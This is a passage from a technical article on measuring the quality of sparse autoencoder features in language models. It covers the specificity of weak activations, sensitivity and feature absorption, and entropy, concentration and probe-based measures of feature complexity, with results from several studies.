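A feature's strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present. In that case, a specificity of 25% at the weakest strengths is not a fault, just as a 25% forecast of rain is not wrong if it rains on a quarter of the days with that forecast. Alternatively, strength may represent how central an example is to the concept, so that the bridge itself activates the feature more strongly than other San Francisco landmarks do. The feature for transit infrastructure fires weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. A strict rater would reject this text, though a through-hole clearly resembles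 a tunnel because both let something pass through.

The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strengths. A better description would then raise the specificity there.

Two other explanations treat weak activations as noise. The first is interference inside the language model. When features share dimensions, a strong feature can slightly activate another whose direction is not at right angles to its own, and no improvement to the SAE would remove this overlap. The second is an imperfect dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that an SAE mixes correlated features together if it uses too few features per token on average, a number that researchers choose before training. A mixed feature could easily match one concept when it fires strongly and a jumble of concepts when it fires weakly.

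Bricken and colleagues found a hint that some of the noise is specific to one training run. They trained a second one-layer model from a different random start, extracted its features, and found one that closely matched the Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91. The second feature was more specific at strengths between 0 and 1. Both models learned from the same data, so the concept itself can't explain the difference. But the language model and the SAE both changed, so the comparison can't separate interference from a poor dictionary.

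In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested more directly what activation strength means. They used intruder tests on SAEs for a small language model. Each test combined four texts that activate a feature, all from the same tenth of its activation range, with one intruder that doesn't activate it. Language models found the intruder up to 20% more often when the four texts came from the strongest tenth than when they came from the weakest. Even with the weakest tenth, they did clearly better than the 20% expected from guessing, and for the most interpretable features their accuracy stayed above 75%. So at least some weak activations carry information about the concept.

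Paulo and Belrose then changed the task so that all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of the activation range. In 51% of trials, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weakest text among the strongest, but it picked out a strong text among weak ones in only about 13%, below the 20% expected from guessing. These results don't fit a feature that is simply on or off, because strong and weak examples would then look alike and the model would have to guess. They also don't fit a feature whose strength measures the degree of a concept, because the two cases should then be about equally easy. They would make sense if strong examples share an obvious pattern and weak ones are a mixture, so that only a weak text stands out.

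That result counts against a common working assumption, stated for example by Kim and colleagues, that a feature's activation strength can quantify how strongly its concept is present in a text. Paulo and Belrose think this is likely true of a few features, but they saw no clear evidence of such features in the averages.

### Whether weak activations can be ignored

Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about low specificity at the weakest strengths. They argue that the largest activations are specific and affect the model's behaviour most. They also observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity at the weak end without increasing reconstruction error much. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) gives a geometric reason for doing this. A larger activation tends to mean that the model's activity points more closely in the direction the feature detects, so a very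 small one probably means that the feature has detected nothing.

Many researchers therefore apply a cut-off, but they use different ones. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the kinds of text on which one language model does better than another, collects up to 50 of the words that activate a feature most. It keeps those whose activation is in the top 75% or above a quarter of the feature's maximum. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measures how common a feature is by counting only activations above the median of all positive activations in the SAE, which by definition excludes about half of them. Because the threshold is the same for every feature, a feature with mostly weak activations could lose nearly all of them, while another could lose very few.

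The argument from impact is strongest for a one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues explain that in such a model, a feature's effect on the output is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They concede that the argument rests on conjecture and heuristics for deeper models.

Weak activations are also numerous. Suppose that 300 features are active on a token, 20 of them at a strength of 5 and 280 at a strength of 0.5. If their directions are all at right angles to each other, the weak ones contribute only 12% of the squared length of the reconstructed activity, which is why deleting them barely affects the reconstruction error. But their strengths add up to 140, against 100 for the strong ones. A later part of the network that weighted all 300 equally would therefore receive more total input from the weak features than from the strong ones. Someone who had explained a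 later feature as a combination of earlier ones would then understand it only when the earlier ones were strong.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) suggests that information removed from a feature's weak activations reappears elsewhere. One feature in the paper fires inside the explanatory notes of Python code in the top 70% of its range, but in all sorts of contexts below that. To prevent this, the researchers trained SAEs and transcoders (similar networks that predict an MLP's output from its input) in which every activation is either 0 or 1. The average feature became more interpretable, but the reconstructions became less accurate. The binary transcoders also had more features that fired extremely often, and these tended to be hard to interpret. One fired on more than half of all tokens, while no feature in the ordinary version fired on more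 than a tenth. When the researchers weighted each feature by how often it fires, the ordinary version scored slightly better on interpretability.

Quirke and colleagues hypothesize that the network had moved the information it would normally store in weak activations into these very common features. If they are right, a threshold makes a dictionary look cleaner without explaining what the weak activations were for.

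The method of counting activations can change a feature's specificity score a lot. Suppose a feature has 900 weak activations and 100 strong ones. The weak ones have an average strength of 0.5 and are correct 10% of the time, while the strong ones have an average strength of 7 and are correct 98% of the time. The feature's specificity is 19% if every activation counts equally. It is 64% if each counts in proportion to its strength, as in a plot that Bricken and colleagues used to judge how much false activations matter. A threshold that removes the weak activations raises specificity to 98%, but it also removes 90 of the 188 tokens on which the feature was right. This cuts sensitivity by almost half, so anyone who measures specificity above a threshold should measure sensitivity above the same threshold.

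For most purposes, it is better to report specificity separately for each range of activation strength, along with the share of activations in that range. The description can also be split by strength. The Golden Gate feature, for example, might be described as "the Golden Gate Bridge at high strengths, and other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks at lower ones", and an assessor could test each part of the description on the activations it covers.

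## Measuring sensitivity: does the feature fire whenever the concept is there?

Sensitivity starts from the concept instead of the feature:

sensitivity = P(feature active | concept present)

In the table of a million tokens above, sensitivity is 810 / 1,300, or 62%. Most machine-learning papers call this quantity recall, but Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" to mean specificity.

Sensitivity and specificity can conflict. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples. They say a feature detects the concept if it fires on all of them, even if it fires on other inputs too. Matching the concept exactly is harder, because the feature must also fire on nothing else. A feature in a standard SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can match a concept exactly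 only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. When other inputs surround the concept, no flat boundary can do this, and a single feature must either miss some examples or fire on some other inputs.

Measured sensitivity also depends on the unit counted. Tokens are a natural unit for Arabic script, since every token either is or isn't in that script. For the Golden Gate Bridge, it makes more sense to count a whole mention as a hit if the feature fires anywhere in it, because a feature that fires on "Gate" but not on "the" has hardly missed anything.

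### Why sensitivity is harder to measure

A researcher can get test cases for specificity by collecting the tokens on which the feature fires. Test cases for sensitivity are harder to get, because someone has to find examples of the concept without using the feature. Reading random text is impractical when the concept is rare. In the million-token sample, only 490 of the 999,000 inactive tokens are misses, or about one in 2,000. A keyword search is faster but biased, since a search for "Golden Gate Bridge" won't find a text that refers to the bridge only as "the big red one in San Francisco". For this reason, Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity.

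A feature can also seem to miss examples because its description is too broad, such as "belt" for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt". Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features represent something narrower than their visualisations show, and that the problem is worse for more abstract features. A low score may therefore mean that the description needs improving, or that the feature skips examples for no reason a person could state.

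### Early checks in Arabic and other languages

The formula for Arabic script avoids both difficulties, because it finds Arabic tokens without using the feature and leaves little doubt about what the concept is. Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic feature, which is 81% specific, did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and that a second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When a character takes up two tokens, the main feature typically fires only on the last one, and a third feature fires on the first. The dictionary therefore covers more of the script than any one feature does.

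Templeton and colleagues ran a small test of the Golden Gate feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, after removing any English in brackets. In all six published examples (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek), the feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary.

This is good evidence that the feature doesn't depend on English words, but weak evidence of high sensitivity, because the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article mentions the bridge about as clearly as any sentence could. Even if the six sentences were a random sample of mentions, a feature with a sensitivity of 61% would fire on all six about 5% of the time.

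### Testing without a description

Most earlier attempts to measure sensitivity began with a description. Researchers either had a language model write texts to fit it or, as in a section of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), filtered an existing dataset for passages that did. Either way, an error in the description lowers the score. Tian and colleagues left the description out:

1. They collected 15 short excerpts in which the feature fires and marked the active tokens.
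2. They gave the excerpts to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and asked for new texts that keep what the excerpts share and vary in the ways the excerpts vary.
3. They ran the original model and its SAE on ten new texts.
4. They took the share of new texts that activated the feature as its sensitivity.

One feature in the paper fires on the word "resource". Its excerpts include C code and a question about a folder in a web application. The new texts include a question about configuring a resource directory in Python and a warning about heavy computation during resource allocation. If the feature fired on eight of ten such texts, its sensitivity would be 80%. In early trials, the researchers also gave the language model an automated description of the feature, but the new texts then activated it less often. They think this was because some descriptions were too general.

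Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with 1 million features trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features, but only 2,061 passed their filters for frequency and for firing on shortened excerpts, so the results cover only fairly common features that need little context.

Most of the 2,061 features scored well on sensitivity. For 1,347 of them, a language model could predict activations from a description with a score of at least 0.9. Of these apparently well-understood features, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Some low scores are due to chance, because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature that fires on 80% of such texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, which could explain some of the 82, but it would almost never score 0.2 or less. Eight features scored zero, though for three of them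 the cause may be the generated texts, which began with the target words and gave the model no earlier context.

Tian and colleagues then checked whether the missed texts really resembled the excerpts. Annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's excerpts, without knowing where each text came from:

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the excerpts |
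| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Only one of the 62 missed texts was rated "unrelated", so badly generated texts explain few of the misses. With 24 real texts, the gap between 79% and 83% could easily be chance. But a text that people can't tell apart from the excerpts may still lack something the feature responds to, especially if 15 excerpts of about 20 tokens don't make the pattern clear.

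The method measures how reliably a feature fires on texts like those that already activate it, so a feature can score high without covering the concept in its description. Suppose a feature is described as "harmful requests" but fires only on requests about weapons. All 15 excerpts will be about weapons, and so will the new texts. The feature could score 100% and still miss every request about fraud. To test coverage, an assessor still needs examples chosen from the concept in the description.

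### Wider dictionaries

Sensitivity tends to fall as the number of features in an SAE grows. In the GemmaScope collection, Tian and colleagues found average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million. The decline persisted when they changed the filter's cut-off and when they corrected for how often features fire. They also found it in smaller SAEs of seven designs.

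At a given width, SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for rare features in Top-k SAEs. The paper measured how often a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. When width and the number of active features, k, were varied separately for GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 cut the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the width barely changed it.

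The proposed explanation is that a feature just above the top-k cut-off can drop below it after a small change in wording. In one case, paraphrasing a sentence without changing its content moved a feature from 128th, the last rank allowed, to 155th. Activations closest to the cut-off disappeared 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

The two studies may disagree because they test different activations. Tian and colleagues take ten of their 15 excerpts from a feature's strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues count every activation, including the marginal ones that a larger k allows. Huang and colleagues also average activity over all of a text's tokens before applying the SAE, which may obscure a feature that fires on one word. They note that a paraphrase can remove what a feature responds to if the feature tracks a particular word or point of grammar.

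Huang and colleagues also tried to raise sensitivity by adding a penalty during training. The penalty applied when a feature was active on a text but, on a paraphrase of that text, did not score clearly above the features just below the cut-off. On texts they had not used to choose the method's settings, the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and sensitivity fell slightly on Gemma 2 9B.

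### Feature splitting and absorption

A small dictionary may have one feature for maths, while a larger one has separate features for algebra, geometry and so on. Researchers call this feature splitting. It is not necessarily a problem, because each new feature can have its own accurate description.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The larger dictionary still has a feature that seems to respond to maths in general, but this feature doesn't fire on algebra, where the algebra feature fires instead. Someone who reads the maths feature's strongest examples will see geometry, calculus and statistics, and will probably describe it as "maths", because those examples don't show that it fails to fire on algebra.

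Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the sparsity penalty can reward this arrangement. Suppose 25% of inputs are about maths, and 5% of all inputs are about algebra in particular. The language model represents algebra as the sum of a maths direction and an algebra direction, each at strength 1. If the SAE uses two separate features, the average sum of strengths is:

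0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

The SAE can instead add the maths direction to the algebra feature's own direction and switch the maths feature off whenever the algebra feature fires. One feature then does the work of two on algebra texts:

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25

Both versions reconstruct the activity perfectly, so training favours the second, which has the lower penalty. If every direction must have length 1, the combined algebra feature needs a strength of √2, and the total is 0.27, still below 0.30. A Top-k SAE has no such penalty, but absorption still helps it by freeing one of its k places for another feature.

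Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed version. If the strength of the general feature varied, absorption was often partial. In one example, the general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when the specific one was present. Some weak activations may therefore be correct detections that another feature has partly absorbed, and a threshold that removes them would create misses.

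### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in real language models, Chanin and colleagues chose an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activity at each word. For every letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, and found the SAE feature whose direction was closest to the probe's.

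One feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. That feature's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so its total contribution was similar.

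The researchers ran two interventions to test whether the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" feature to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S. Setting it to zero after removing the "starts with S" part from its direction had no significant effect. The information about the first letter had therefore moved into the "short" feature.

To measure how common this is, they calculated an absorption rate:

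absorption rate = absorbed cases / cases the probe classifies correctly

A case counts as absorbed if none of the main features for the letter fires and one other feature, which points partly in the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the answer. This undercounts absorption because it misses partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the letter together. Absorption still appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token.

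Spelling may be an extreme case, because every word has a first letter and frequent words often have their own features. The experiment doesn't show how often a feature for a topic such as maths has these gaps.

### Attempts to reduce absorption

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty calculated over a batch of inputs instead of one input at a time. It pairs each feature with another whose direction is similar. For each feature in the pair, it sums the squared strengths over the batch and takes the square root, then adds the two roots. In a batch of 100 inputs from the maths example, with five about algebra and 20 about other maths, separate features give √25 + √5, or 7.2. Absorption gives √20 + √10, or 7.6, so the penalty favours separate features. The method multiplies the penalty by the squared similarity of the two directions, to avoid merging unrelated features.

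Jin and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 features, and averaged the results over five training runs of each kind. A Batch Top-k SAE limits the average number of active features over a batch, and their own method adds its penalty to this design. OrtSAE discourages features from having similar directions. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activity on their own.

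| SAE | Absorption | Score for descriptions | Preservation of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Top-k | 0.191 | 0.931 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.930 | 0.9615 |
| Batch Top-k with the new penalty | 0.066 | 0.931 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.931 | 0.9597 |

The new penalty in *C2R* cut absorption by about two thirds, although results varied too much between runs to distinguish it clearly from OrtSAE. The Matryoshka SAE had the least absorption but was slightly less accurate. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also falls as they get wider, so reducing absorption doesn't remove every cause of misses. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) also reports less absorption, after changing training to disrupt which words occur together.

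The description score, which measures how well descriptions predict activations on new text, is almost the same in all four rows, although absorption ranges from 0.191 to 0.036. An assessor could not tell from this score alone that a feature has gaps.

### When the feature is silent

If a feature has low sensitivity, the concept may be present even when the feature doesn't fire. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages contain a harmful request, and a feature fires on 60 of these and on nothing else. Its specificity is perfect, but 40 of the 9,940 messages on which it doesn't fire contain a harmful request. Knowing that the feature didn't fire on a message therefore lowers the probability of a harmful request from 1% to about 0.4%.

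Absorption makes this worse because its misses are systematic. The "starts with S" feature would probably miss "short" again in the next text, so checking more texts of the same kind adds little evidence. Combinations of concepts may also cause misses. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that, in experiments on artificial data, some features that fired for a concept on its own stopped firing when a second concept was present, though the effect was mild.

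An assessor can look for gaps by dividing a concept such as mathematics into kinds, such as algebra, geometry and statistics, and measuring sensitivity for each. If another feature fires on the examples the first one misses, the two together can detect the concept, as with the Arabic features. When labelled examples are available, a linear probe may be safer. In the first-letter experiment, none of the GemmaScope SAEs had features that identified letters as well as the probes did.

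## Measuring how simple or complex a feature is

A feature can have high specificity and sensitivity without being informative. If a dictionary had one feature for each token in the model's vocabulary, every feature would have a perfect description, such as "the token 'bridge'", with 100% specificity and sensitivity. But the dictionary would be useless, because anyone could get the same information by reading the text. Assessors therefore also consider how simple or complex a feature is, and there are several ways to measure this.

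### From single tokens to abstract properties

Features range from single tokens to properties that two texts can share without having a word in common:

| Type | Example | What the active excerpts share |
|---|---|---|
| One token | "trainers" | The token, whatever it means |
| A token in a context | "the" in mathematical prose | The token and its surroundings |
| A kind of text | DNA sequences | Characters and format |
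| A named thing | The Golden Gate Bridge | One object, under names in several languages |
| A topic | Mathematics | Subject matter |
| An abstract property | A writer gives up one plan and tries another | A relation between events |

The "trainers" feature comes from an untrained language model with random weights, studied by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The excerpts that activate it most strongly are about tennis coaches, running shoes and training equipment.

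A feature is token-level if particular words, phrases or characters explain its activity. It is conceptual if it responds to the same meaning across different wordings, languages or media. Features in the first three rows of the table are token-level, and those in the other rows can be conceptual.

You can't tell which type a feature is from its description alone. In a trained network, Heap and colleagues found a feature described as being about economic concepts, development and business, which sounds like a topic. But the three excerpts that activate it most strongly all contain the words "Economic Development", so the feature may respond mainly to that phrase.

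### Three meanings of "complex"

A feature can be complex because no particular words account for it, because the network needs a lot of computation to detect it, or because the idea is abstract to a human reader. These properties often go together, but any of them can occur without the others:

| Feature | Tied to particular words? | Computation needed | Abstract to a reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
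| The token "justice" | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| "The" in mathematical prose | Yes | Some | No |
| Whatever token comes first in a text | No | Very little | No |
| Whiskers in photographs | Not applicable | A lot | No |
| Giving up one plan for another | No | Probably a lot | Yes |

A feature for the token "justice" has an abstract label, but the network can detect the token without representing the concept of justice. The network has to combine the token "the" with information from earlier in the text to detect "the" in mathematical prose, although a reader would find nothing abstract about that feature. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the image model studied, features for whiskers were among the most complex to compute, while features for sky were among the simplest.

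Since the meanings come apart, a single "complexity score" is hard to interpret without knowing which of them it measures.

### Entropy over tokens

Heap and colleagues noticed that many features fire on only one token or a handful of them. To measure this, they added up a feature's activation on each token and calculated the entropy of the result:

p(t) = activation on token t / activation on all tokens

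entropy = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Suppose one feature has 97% of its activation on "trainers" and 3% on "trainer". Its entropy is 0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.06, or about 0.2 bits. A feature with its activation spread evenly over 32 tokens has an entropy of log₂ 32, or 5 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is 1.1 for the first feature and 32 for the second.

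Heap and colleagues trained SAEs at several depths in models from Pythia, a family of open language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with copies of these models that had random weights. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random copies, entropy was usually lower, and the features didn't become more complex with depth.

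A random network can produce token-level features because each token enters it as a fixed list of numbers. Random weights transform that list in much the same way each time the token appears, so an SAE can still find a direction for it. One such feature fires on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark, a comic-book character. A language model described it as nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something. That description makes the feature sound far more abstract than it is, and the feature's low entropy would reveal the mismatch.

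High entropy is harder to interpret. As a control, Heap and colleagues took a trained model and replaced the input for each token with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared, so nothing linked one occurrence of a word to the next. The features had consistently high entropy because they fired on a jumble of tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore say that entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness.

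Trained networks also have features like this. One, in a middle layer of the largest model Heap and colleagues studied, fires on "in JDK", on a placeholder symbol in a geometry text and on part of a line of Python code. Its description covers punctuation, prepositions and determiners, and would fit almost any text.

Combining entropy with a score for how well the description predicts activations gives a better way to separate concepts from noise than either measure alone. The control features had high entropy and poor description scores. In the randomised networks, description scores tended to fall as entropy rose. Only the trained model had features that were high on both, which fired on many different tokens and still had an accurate description. Average description scores alone had often failed to separate trained networks from random ones.

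Entropy also depends on how one counts tokens. Many tokenisers treat "small", "Small" and the same words with a space in front as four different tokens. A feature that fired equally on all four would have an entropy of 2 bits, even though it responds to one word. The number of excerpts also limits entropy. With ten excerpts and one active token in each, entropy can't exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

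Heap and colleagues used only each feature's strongest excerpts, which can make a feature look simpler than it is. For example, the ten strongest excerpts for the invented fruit feature all mention watermelon. If the feature fired only on the "watermelon" token in each of them, its entropy would be zero, but adding weaker excerpts about mangoes and peaches would raise it. Entropy also doesn't account for context, so a feature for "the" in mathematics gets the same score as one for "the" everywhere.

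### The share of the top 30 tokens

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use a simpler ratio alongside entropy:

concentration = activation on the top 30 tokens / activation on all tokens

The ratio is easy to explain, but it can't distinguish between features that fire on only a few tokens. The "trainers" feature above would have a concentration of 100%, and the feature spread over 32 tokens would still have 94%. A feature spread evenly over 300 tokens would have 10%.

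Concentration also depends on how the 30 tokens are chosen. Ma and colleagues rank tokens by their average activation, not by how much they contribute to the total. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times on "wait" with an average strength of 5, and once each on 30 rare tokens with a strength of 8. Unless a minimum count excludes the rare tokens, they fill all 30 places. Concentration is then 240 / 5,240, or about 5%, even though nearly all of the feature's activation is on "wait".

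A feature from a later layer isn't necessarily more complex. In Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, the middle layers had lower concentration and higher entropy than the early and late ones. Ma and colleagues say that early layers mostly process words, while late layers increasingly specialise in predicting the next token. In the Pythia models, however, entropy rose with depth. The difference could be due to the models, the texts, or the fact that Heap and colleagues looked only at the strongest excerpts.

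Ma and colleagues also measured concentration for features that might represent reasoning. For each model, layer and collection of reasoning texts, they chose the 100 features whose activation best separated those texts from ordinary web text. One collection consists of difficult maths problems with worked solutions, and the other of questions from many fields with written-out reasoning. The average concentrations included:

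| Model and layer | Maths problems | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 27 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

In the main experiments, between 30% and 78% of the chosen features had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens. The scores are consistently lower for the maths problems, so a concentration score is meaningful only if the reader knows which text it was measured on. Part of the gap may arise because the 100 features were chosen separately for each collection of text.

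A feature with low concentration can also still depend on particular words. The features from layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B had the lowest average concentration on the maths problems, yet 90 of the 100 became more active when Ma and colleagues inserted a few associated tokens into ordinary text. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, which had a slightly higher average, the number was 45. A feature could have low concentration because any one of several hundred words is enough to activate it.

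### Predicting a feature from short word patterns

Entropy and concentration count single tokens, so they can miss a feature that responds to a fixed phrase. A more direct test is to look for a short pattern of words that predicts when the feature fires. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this with an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph:

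1. They took up to 16 random texts that activate a feature.
2. They cut each text from the front to find the shortest ending that still activated the feature at half its original strength or more.
3. They replaced each remaining token in turn with a blank. If the feature still fired, that position became a wildcard, which any token can fill.
4. They put a blank in front of the text to check whether the feature depends on a token's position.
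5. They tested the resulting patterns on other text, including up to 16 further activations.

Suppose a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but not on other uses of "stop". Cutting the text down to "stop" would turn the feature off, so the pattern would keep the word before it. A description such as "the word 'stop'" leaves out that detail. Gao and colleagues cite a real feature of this kind whose broad description got a high automated score.

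The paper reports precision and recall for each feature's patterns. Precision is the share of pattern matches on which the feature fires, and recall is the share of the feature's activations that the patterns predict. If the patterns are treated as the description, precision is the feature's sensitivity and recall is its specificity. One feature has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its patterns are nearly always right but miss almost half of its activations. Another has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, so word patterns explain almost nothing about it.

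A feature could have low recall because it represents a concept, but a long list of phrases or noise could also produce a low score. In the earlier example of a feature that fires equally on 32 words, sixteen random examples would contain about 13 of the words on average, so the patterns would predict only about 40% of new activations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures "only very simple patterns".

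A high score can also mislead if the feature fires on most tokens. One of their SAEs for GPT-2 had 2,048 features, with 512 active on each token, and many features fired so often that they were trivial to predict. Apart from such cases, word patterns best predicted features from SAEs with many features in total and few active per token.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the real activations with the patterns' predictions, rebuilt GPT-2's internal activity from those predictions, and measured how well the model still predicted text. It did better than would be possible using only pairs of adjacent tokens, and did best with larger, sparser dictionaries. Simple patterns therefore capture some, but far from all, of what the features contribute to the model.

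*Tokenized SAEs* tests which features fire when GPT-2 is given a single token with no other text. In layer 8 of the model's 12 layers, 76% of the features in a public SAE could be activated by a single token. The paper estimates that 35% to 45% of features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. A minority of features responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these looked more semantic when the researchers read their examples.

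This test shows that a token can be enough to activate a feature, not that the feature needs that token. A feature for French text would probably fire on the word "bonjour" alone, but it would also fire on French sentences without it.

### Why word features are so common

One reason is that some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one in the text that SAEs learn from. *Tokenized SAEs* also reports that GPT-2's activity at a token is usually similar to what it would be if the model saw only the last three tokens. An SAE can therefore reduce its reconstruction error efficiently by learning common short sequences.

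To remove this incentive, the researchers stored one list of numbers for each token and added it to the reconstruction automatically. The features no longer had to encode which token was present, and fewer than 5% of them fired on a lone token. They also rated features by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average rating for a Top-k SAE rose from 1.7 to 3.0. The researchers rated only 20 features, so they treat the result as preliminary.

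Ma and colleagues give a second reason, which would apply even if every sequence were equally common. Suppose that reasoning in a text always comes with a cue such as "wait", which has its own direction at strength 3. The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text. In one text, it is spread over 100 other directions, all at right angles to each other and each at strength 0.3. The two parts have the same squared length, since 3² = 9 and 100 × 0.3² = 9.

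If λ is 1, the loss is lowest when the SAE subtracts 0.5 from each strength and sets any negative result to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 2.5, while the other 100 directions are set to zero. Ma and colleagues prove more generally that, when the strengths are random, the surviving part of the variable component shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A Top-k SAE has a similar bias, because it can keep only a few of the 100 directions.

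The proof assumes that the dictionary already contains exactly the right directions, and it doesn't describe how a real SAE learns them. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments. The proof does explain how a feature could separate reasoning from other text very well while detecting only a word that tends to accompany reasoning.

### How early a probe can read the feature

Fel and colleagues measured the computation behind a feature by testing how early in a network the feature becomes easy to read. They used a method related to SAEs to extract 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. They then used a linear probe at each earlier layer to predict each feature's strength.

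The calculation uses V-information, a measure of how much a layer helps a limited kind of predictor, in this case a linear probe:

V-information = uncertainty without the layer − uncertainty with the layer

complexity = 1 − average V-information over all layers

Ordinary mutual information would not work here because it ignores how hard the information is to decode. Fel and colleagues give the example of an encrypted photograph. It contains the same information as the original, but no simple predictor could use it to predict whether the photograph shows a dog.

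In an invented network with four layers, suppose that a V-information of 0 means the probe learns nothing and 1 means it predicts the feature perfectly:

| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Whiskers | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

A high score therefore means that the feature becomes readable late. (The sentence that explains the score in the paper has the direction reversed, but the results follow the formula.)

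Fel and colleagues grouped the 10,000 features into 150 clusters and looked closely at 30 of them. The simple clusters included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Clusters for parts of people and for trademarks had medium complexity. The most complex were whiskers and insect legs, followed by other shapes and parts such as ears and curves.

A human reader would reverse this order and call trademarks more complex than whiskers, because a trademark is a legal and commercial idea and whiskers are concrete enough for a small child to point to. The network may detect trademarks by their typical appearance, which takes less computation than tracing a thin whisker through an image. So a feature can be complex by this measure without being abstract.

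The score is also related to how the network learns. Features that became readable late in the network also tended to appear late in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. By the end of training, complex features contributed less to the network's decisions than simple ones, although this pattern was absent after the first pass through the training images. The most important 1% of features became simpler during training. The researchers extracted new features at each stage, so this trend describes the group rather than the history of particular features. It suggests that this kind of complexity depends on the network as well as the concept.

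The method assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. If a layer contains the information in another form, the probe misses it and the score is too high. Fel and colleagues concede that networks clearly violate this assumption early in training.

In a language model, the score could distinguish features that entropy cannot. A probe on the input to the first layer could detect "the", but it could not reliably detect "the in mathematical prose", because attention has not yet brought in information about the surrounding text.

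### Sorting features into surface rules and concepts

Entropy and probes don't ask what a feature means. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, had a language model make that judgment. The model read ten strong examples of a feature, each from a different document, without knowing which kind of SAE the feature came from or how strongly it fired. It then assigned one of three levels:

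| Level | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 0: No rule | No reusable rule covers at least six of the ten examples |
| 1: Surface rule | One surface rule explains at least eight |
| 2: Concept | A meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six, and no surface rule is enough |

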